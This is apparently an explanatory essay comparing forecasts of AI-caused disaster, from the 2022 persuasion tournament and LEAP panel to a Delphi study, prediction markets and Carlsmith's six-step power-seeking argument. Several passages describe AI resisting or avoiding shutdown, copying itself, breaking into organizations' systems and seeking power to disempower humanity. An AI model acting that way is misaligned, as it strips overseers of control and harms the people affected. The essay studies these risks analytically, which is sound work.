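The Forecasting Research Institute had expected discussion to bring the groups closer to agreement, according to Morris. But when it announced the results, it reported that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others.

The teams' written summaries record substantive arguments on both sides. Forecasters who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They expected people to defend themselves, regulate AI, and keep it away from critical systems. Those who gave high figures replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, or might use up resources that people need without wishing to harm them. They also thought that companies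 would hand critical systems over to AI because it was efficient, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

None of these arguments was decisive, and many participants had probably met some of them before. Moving someone from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence that is about eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and a familiar argument is seldom that strong. Participants could also have moved because intelligent people on the other side disagreed with them. If both groups had given the other's judgment the same weight as their own, and pooled the two medians with the geometric mean of odds, they would have met at about 1.1%. They did not, which suggests each side thought its own judgment was better.

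The format didn't help the two groups persuade each other. Some participants later said that they were tired from months of work by the time experts and superforecasters met, and that they weren't required to post in the forum at that stage. Others blamed the slow exchange of written comments, or thought that starting in separate teams had made people loyal to their own side. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI advances hype, so he was unprepared to explain to them why he disagreed.

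The two sides often made similar forecasts about the next few years despite disagreeing about extinction. Where their short-range forecasts matched, the outcomes can't show which side is right about 2100. Morris concludes that at least some of the short-range questions were poor indicators of long-range danger.

### The 2023 follow-up

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people, more contact between them and a search for better tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff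 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the size of the initial gap is not evidence of how opinion is divided in general.

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The tournament defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Unlike the questions in the surveys of AI researchers, this definition did not include a loss of control that left the population large and prosperous.

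Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
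| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures and none raised them, but debate was not the main reason. Three of the six said that in the weeks after GPT-4's release, governments and the public had responded to AI better than they had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their figures and four lowered them. To reach the concerned group's 20%, the median sceptic would have needed evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe was coming as if it was not.

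Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether a few people would survive doesn't explain it either. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%. The ratio is smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's median is still 32 times the sceptics'.

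### Questions that might change minds

Participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They wanted questions that would have answers by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and then the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. She will lower her figure to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures must average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), because someone who expected to end up lower should lower her estimate now. A good crux makes the two possible figures very different while leaving a real chance of each.

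One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them. If no such AI were found, the concerned group would be reassured, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. For a typical pair with one person from each side, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

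The participants answered in 2023, before AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations in 2026. Those break-ins resemble the demonstrations that the sceptics asked for, but an agent can break into a computer without being able to copy itself or resist being shut down. The more of these abilities a sceptic thinks the agents had, the more the break-ins should change her view.

Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about whether research on aligning AI with human intentions would succeed. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that tried to gain power. The economic effects of AI, though often debated, were a weak crux for both. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer changing their mind would suggest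 surprising new evidence. Relying on peers in this way could also make a group slow to change its views, if everyone is waiting for someone else to do so first.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would settle the matter, because they would already disagree less if they had one. Two people who confidently predict opposite results from a test are an exception, because they can settle their argument by running it. But the sides in this debate often make similar predictions about the near future, so they have few such tests.

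### A disagreement about time

The two sides were closer on some questions about the more distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some sceptics argued that strong physical abilities, as well as cognitive ones, would be important for AI to do severe harm, and that many tasks would continue to need people.

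The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two estimates are much closer than the groups' estimates for 2100, which differ by a factor of more than 100, but the question covered a longer period and also included milder outcomes. The similar totals therefore don't show that the two sides expect the same disaster at different dates, because a sceptic who mainly feared centuries of misery could give the same answer as a concerned participant who mainly feared extinction.

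The two groups gave different dates because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of other species, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this willingness might not be a matter of temperament, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it will happen, while those who expect no break can point to history.

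### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in all, apparently because it treats each date as a separate question. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

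| Result achieved by AI | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

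The superforecasters had expected the first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, about ten years too late, and the experts in 2030, about five years too late.

On climate technology both groups made the opposite mistake, and the experts' mistake was larger. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. On these questions the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields. That was the better guess for AI and the worse one for climate, so the experts' advantage on AI may owe something to a general faith in technology. (The experts in the two fields were different people, which makes this harder to judge.)

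Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and it slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which simple rules tend to predict well.

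The institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions was correlated with beliefs about long-range risk, and all of the correlations were close to zero. With about 170 participants, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08 in either direction, so the study would probably have found a strong link. It could have missed a weak one, because a score based on 38 questions is a rough measure of a person's skill.

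### Whom to trust about 2100

Some readers side with the superforecasters because most experts have no forecasting record to compare with theirs. One commenter on the 2023 project argued that long arguments about the future are usually unreliable, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people who have predicted well before is probably not good enough to be an exception. He added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, since their work would be among the most important in history if they were right.

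The superforecasters' records come mostly from short-range political and economic questions, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to a new technology and a horizon of 78 years. Not all good forecasters give low figures, either. The Samotsvety team, whose members also have strong records, gave an aggregate estimate of 9.7% for AI, though they were answering a different question.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, seem to support the lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, but that group of experts contained only five people. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters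 are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may just know one another's opinions.

The results on AI progress give some support to the experts. The four outcomes in the table are not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all of the scores. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. If the four count as only one observation, the factor is about 2.8, the fourth root of 65. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts about 74% of the weight. Her estimate of extinction by 2100, averaged from the two medians with these weights, would rise from 1.7% to 2.3%.

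Even this small increase depends on the idea that people who are better at forecasting test scores are also better at forecasting extinction, and the lack of correlation doesn't support that idea. An Olympiad medal shows that AI is learning mathematics quickly, but it has little bearing on the superforecasters' other reasons for doubt, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places or the chance that governments would step in.

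After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap.

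The rise may be partly due to a change in the question's wording. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction with no cause specified. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes in the main tournament was already 1%.

The participants made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the medians reflect opinion at that time. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been more accurate on a question that matters much more than a test score. Humanity's survival until 2030 will not help show which group was more accurate, because the median forecast in each put the chance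 of AI causing extinction by then at 0.02% or less.

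## Two expert panels of 2025 and 2026: from fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the LEAP panel to track changes of opinion and score forecasts as outcomes become known. Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study while LEAP was getting under way. Both groups of experts considered disasters well short of extinction, and their results seem to conflict. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from a single kind of AI risk at more than 20% within five years. LEAP's figures imply a lower chance, over a similar period, of an event that could kill as few as fifty people.

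### The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and will run through 2028. It started with more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. They answer a new set of questions in each wave and write down their reasons.

In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the general public 35%. In the tournament, the superforecasters had given extinction a much lower probability than the experts did. Here they gave the higher figure, so their doubts about extinction don't seem to come from a general belief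 that AI is safe.

Assuming the event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For the experts, this implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 (62% × 25%) and 31% by 2035, though the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. If "by" means the end of the year, these figures correspond to a risk of about 3% a year through 2031, 5% a year from 2032 to 2035, and 4% a year after that. The experts therefore seem to expect the yearly risk to be highest in the early 2030s, but the difference is small.

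The causes panelists named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Panelists named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Because damage alone can meet the threshold, the chance of an accident with fifty deaths must be lower than 62%.

### Slow and rapid progress

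Panelists gave two estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, one assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and one assuming rapid progress. The table shows the experts' medians.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The rapid-scenario figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, where the question did not assume a particular speed of progress. The institute describes the difference between its scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The ratio for 2030 is larger but less reliable, because it depends on a figure of less than one in a thousand.

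Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The panel's forecasts gave some support to the idea that governments will act. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put a 50% chance on the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

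The fivefold gap describes what the panelists believe. It does not measure how much danger rapid progress causes, since nobody has observed either scenario. Nor does it isolate the effect the panelists attribute to speed. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress will also imagine conditions that would make it likely, such as companies that cut corners or governments that decline to intervene, and those conditions may be dangerous in themselves.

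Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if they are careless and 2% if they are careful, whatever the speed of progress. But careless companies have an 80% chance of producing rapid progress, and careful ones only 20%. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid should conclude that the companies were 80% likely to be careless, and give catastrophe a probability of 8.4% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%). If she learns that progress was slow, the probability should be 3.6%. Catastrophe is more than twice as likely when progress is rapid, even though slowing AI down would not reduce the risk in this example. The panelists' written reasons show that they think speed is harmful in itself, but the medians don't show how much of the gap they attribute to it.

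The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute divided each person's AI figure by their total, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. If one treats these medians as one person's answers, the 2% AI risk in the slow scenario implies a total risk of about 7% (2% ÷ 0.3), and the risk from causes other than AI is about 5% in both scenarios.

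The share depends on what a forecaster counts as an AI catastrophe. Panelists with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, part of Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, used a narrower definition that included only catastrophes caused by a failure of AI. In October 2024, its 368 forecasters gave a median probability of 35% that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to such a failure.

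### What the panel's scenario percentages meant

Combining the slow and rapid figures into one overall forecast requires the probability of each scenario. The institute's first LEAP report, in 2025, seemed to provide these probabilities. It said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which left about half for a moderate scenario in between.

Readers found two problems. First, the panelists had considered which scenario would best match reality, and a world can be closest to the rapid scenario without containing everything in its description. The second problem was more serious. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, so the answers were predicted vote shares. Someone certain that the vote would split 23% "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid" while seeing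 no chance that it would come first.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not affect the catastrophe figures from the ninth wave, because they assume a scenario. But it means nobody can use the 23% and 28% as weights to turn those figures into an unconditional forecast. The published results also give no catastrophe figure for the moderate scenario, which the experts expected to get the most votes.

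### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Some responded to direct invitations, others came through colleagues or professional networks, and some nominated themselves on a public form. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

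Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, the anonymous written comments, and summaries of those comments. A language model wrote at least some of the summaries. In later rounds, the form already contained the experts' previous entries, which saved time but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* gives the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three.

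| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
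| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, so deaths, financial losses or intangible harm alone could make it "catastrophic". LEAP's local disaster spans more than one level of this scale, because an event with fifty deaths is "substantial" while one with $100 billion in damage is "catastrophic".

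The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by September 2030 if governments and organizations add no new AI-specific safeguards. They also gave estimates for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table covers the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
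|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

A risk can have a lower average severity than another but a higher chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment is not among these five, but mitigations lowered its chance of catastrophic harm by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the chance without them must have been about 17%, well above that of false information. With mitigations, the chance was still 12% for environmental harm, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and at least 5% for all 24 risks.

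Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing samples from their own experts and recalculating the mean. The intervals show how much the result might change with another panel of the same kind. They don't mean that the real danger probably lies between 16.9% and 26.4%, since a whole panel can be wrong in the same direction. The exact order of the top few risks is also uncertain, because the intervals overlap heavily and different people rated different risks.

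The mitigation results are hard to interpret. The researchers kept the scenario description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Estimates fell most for the risks rated high to begin with, which also had the most room to fall. One participant, who had lowered an answer by about five points, wondered how much of the change came from a preference for round numbers.

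### Why the two panels seem to disagree

LEAP's medians imply about a 16% chance, by 2031, of an event with fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing something much worse by 2030. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They did not ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

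If the risks are correlated, the chance of at least one catastrophe can be much lower. Suppose there is a 20% chance that society handles AI badly. Each of the 18 risks then has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2.5% if society handles AI well. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 49%, down from 85% if the risks were independent. The overlap between weapons and dangerous capabilities would lower it further.

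But neither overlap nor correlation can bring the total below the figure for the largest single risk. That figure is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, so the chance of at least one catastrophe should be no lower than 21.5%. This is still above LEAP's 16%, even though its threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times LEAP's threshold of fifty.

A better explanation is that LEAP's panelists had to imagine one event, while the Delphi experts could add up losses over five years. The Delphi question was about the level of harm from a risk and did not limit it to one event, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome in the study as "an event". Some experts used totals. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level", which adds up to $100 billion over five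 years, and another made the same claim about financial scams.

LEAP's forecasts show how easily losses can reach the threshold this way. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. Five years at the 2026 level would total $125 billion. Only part of this crime depends on AI, but the figure also leaves out losses not reported to the FBI. A Delphi expert who added up the AI-related share worldwide could therefore consider a "catastrophic" loss almost certain without expecting any single disaster.

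The same applies to jobs. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That loss would count as catastrophic on the scale even if society as a whole became richer.

A reader raised a related objection in the comments on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the forum post that announced the study, wondering how much the probabilities would change if they covered harm from all sources. If they hardly changed, AI might only have become involved in activities that were already dangerous, without increasing the danger. LEAP offers a partial answer for global catastrophes, because it included a question about all causes. The Delphi study has no such comparison.

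Intangible harms probably raised the Delphi figures too. A "total surveillance state" counts as catastrophic, as does a society whose members can no longer tell what is true, and neither requires deaths. LEAP had a separate question on harm to democracy. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies by economic size would be authoritarian by 2040. Intangible harms are an obvious explanation for the high Delphi figures for power centralization and false information. They explain less about the figures for weapons and cyberattacks, where deaths and financial losses come to mind first. Each expert gave a single set of answers per risk, covering all ten kinds of harm, so the results don't show how much of each estimate was for a million deaths.

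The two studies also summarize answers differently, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and LEAP reporting medians. Suppose a fifth of the Delphi experts added up existing losses and put the chance of catastrophe at 80%, while the rest pictured a million deaths and put it at 5%. The mean would be 20%, close to the study's highest figures, and the median would be 5%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was about three times the median. At the same ratio, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%, less than half of LEAP's 16%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check how far the medians fall below the means.

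The scale itself may have pushed the answers up. When people divide points among listed options, they tend to start close to an equal split and adjust too little. With five levels, an equal split gives 20% to each, including "catastrophic", and the highest figures in the study are close to that. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, not even toxic content or AI systems that work less well for some groups than others. Researchers could test this by dividing the top level in two, for example at 100 million deaths. If the two new levels together received a much higher probability than "catastrophic" did before, the form of the question would be part of the reason for the high answers.

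The scale also has an odd gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a trial with six experts, the researchers found that some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year, so they raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up to "catastrophic" or down to "severe".

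The choice of experts may matter as well. The Delphi participants specialized in AI risks, some of them volunteered, and each rated the areas they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts and less well calibrated than experienced forecasters. LEAP recruited more widely, but this may not have made much difference. In its first three waves, which mostly concerned AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons between its professional groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The superforecasters gave 70% for a local disaster, so people outside the field of AI risk do not always give lower figures.

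No one has measured the size of each effect, but accumulated losses and the use of means could explain the gap by themselves. The Delphi percentages are therefore weak evidence about the chance of a million deaths. They are more useful as a guide to which problems worry specialists, though even the ranking depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth by average severity as rated by people who knew the subject.

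LEAP's estimate is easier to use for a local disaster because it concerns one event with a stated threshold. But forecasters outside the panel have given much higher figures.

### Metaculus and Manifold

Prediction platforms have had questions about smaller AI disasters for several years. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, users trade shares with play money. A YES share pays out if the event happens and a NO share if it doesn't, so the price of a YES share serves as a probability. The table gives the most recent figures found for each question.

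| Platform and date | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses | End of 2026 | 25% | 71 |
| Manifold, October 2025 | The same | End of 2028 | 54% | 71 |
| Manifold, October 2025 | The same | End of 2030 | 71% | 71 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 80% | 141 |
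| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 40% | 41 |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Loss of control with over $100 million in damage | End of 2026 | 25% | 26 |

A damage threshold a hundred times lower could explain why the 71% and 80% are so far above LEAP's 16%. An outage that cost $2 billion would count on both platforms but not for LEAP. The threshold can't explain the 40% on Metaculus. Any event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage would also pass LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so LEAP's probability should be at least as high for the same deadline. The Metaculus question is also narrower because it requires a malfunction, which excludes a cyberattack that worked as the attackers intended. The 41 forecasters on Metaculus were more pessimistic than the LEAP panel. They may also have been more pessimistic than earlier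 users of the site, since a member of Samotsvety quoted a Metaculus figure of 25% in October 2024 for the same thresholds and roughly the same deadline.

Saeri and colleagues cite this question to support their own results, which they say are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, since 4% and 40% would count as consistent. The thresholds also differ, with Metaculus using 1,000 deaths and Saeri and colleagues using 1 million.

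Whether a real disaster counts can depend on the platform's rules. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* does not combine damage from separate incidents, which rules out the reasoning that some Delphi experts used. It does combine deaths and losses within one incident, at $10 million per death, so an accident with 70 deaths and $300 million in damage would qualify. The collapse of a building that an AI had designed would count, as would a military strike that an AI carried out against its operators' intentions. A fall in a company's share price because its chatbot said something offensive would not count. If people start a deepfake campaign and an AI partly runs it, the question's creator may cancel the market.

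A probability on such a platform therefore also includes a guess about how someone will apply the rules. A draft question for 2032 from *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion, covered any event "precipitated by AI", and one reply raised the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a doubtful case. Metaculus uses "AI malfunction" instead, which also leaves open what counts as AI.

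Small numbers of participants are another weakness. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least* had eight traders. Its price was 3% for a million deaths by 2030 and only 22% for "never", which implies a 78% chance of a million deaths from rogue AI before 2100. In a market this small, one person with a strong opinion can move the price a long way, and it may stay there until someone else trades.

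The forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two prediction markets. One gave a 44% chance of a disaster with $1 trillion in damage before 2070, and the other gave a lower chance of one with $100 billion in damage or a million deaths. The post concludes that forecasters expect large disasters mostly after 2030. That may be right, but the prices could also differ because the two markets attracted different traders.

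For distant events, even a busy market may not correct a bad price. Suppose that a market on human extinction by the end of 2040 has a YES price of 10%, and a trader in late 2026 is sure that extinction will not happen. She can buy a NO share for 90 cents and collect a dollar fourteen years later, which is a return of about 0.75% a year. If she can earn 5% elsewhere, she should not pay more than about 51 cents for the share. The YES price could therefore rise to 49% before it was worth her while to bet against it. (Play money weakens the comparison with a savings account, but traders on Manifold can still use their money on questions with quicker answers.)

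Traders who expect extinction have the opposite problem, because they could not collect their winnings if they were right. The pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck concludes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that such markets behave more like opinion polls. Disasters well short of extinction raise a similar problem. In the comments on a Manifold market that pays out only if AI kills more than a billion people, one user doubted that many people expected Manifold to survive such a disaster. The user suggested asking instead about a sudden disaster with more than 100 deaths, since the winners could still collect.

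## Arguments broken into steps, with a probability for each

Researchers can estimate the probability of a disaster by listing the steps that would lead to it, estimating the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these chances together. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith used this method to estimate the probability that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070, and arrived at about 5%. Other people have put their own figures into his steps, with results from almost zero to more than 77%.

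### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand what they could gain from power over people and the world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Because power is useful for almost any goal, he fears that such systems would seek it if their goals went wrong. Unlike a melted nuclear reactor, they might also resist the people trying to clean up the damage.

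| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
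| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. The last step can be true without anyone dying, so his 5% is not a probability of extinction.

Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that incentives will be weak, mostly because collections of specialized tools might do the same work without planning or any understanding of power. On the difficulty of building safe versions, he thinks it would be very hard to make a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and testing should expose many of the cases where it would not. He found this step hard to judge and gave it 40%.

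He expects smaller accidents to provide warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, but he also expects some developers to ignore them and others to follow for fear of being left behind. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity might still regain control after a disaster of that size.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six steps, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity even though there is little incentive to. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. He also has a general doubt about the argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and notes that most of the people he discusses it with are already worried.

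### Why the total is so sensitive

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his total had risen above 10%, but the note included no reason and no new figures for the steps. A possible reason appears in his written exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising the 40% for disempowerment, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people may be unable to stop it.

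To explain the new overall probability of 10% by itself, that revision would have to raise the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 78%, with the other five figures unchanged. Earlier dates for advanced AI could not explain the increase alone, because even certainty about the first step would raise the overall probability only to 7.9%. Small increases in several steps would be enough. If the first five figures were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the sixth were unchanged, the overall probability would be 10.4%.

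Multiplying the probabilities turns small differences on each step into a large difference in the total. Suppose one person's probability for every step is 15 percentage points lower than Carlsmith's, and another's is 15 points higher (with the last step capped at 100%). The first person's total is 0.8% and the second's is 18.4%, about 23 times as high.

Carlsmith found the same instability in his own judgment. His total varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low and high figures for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

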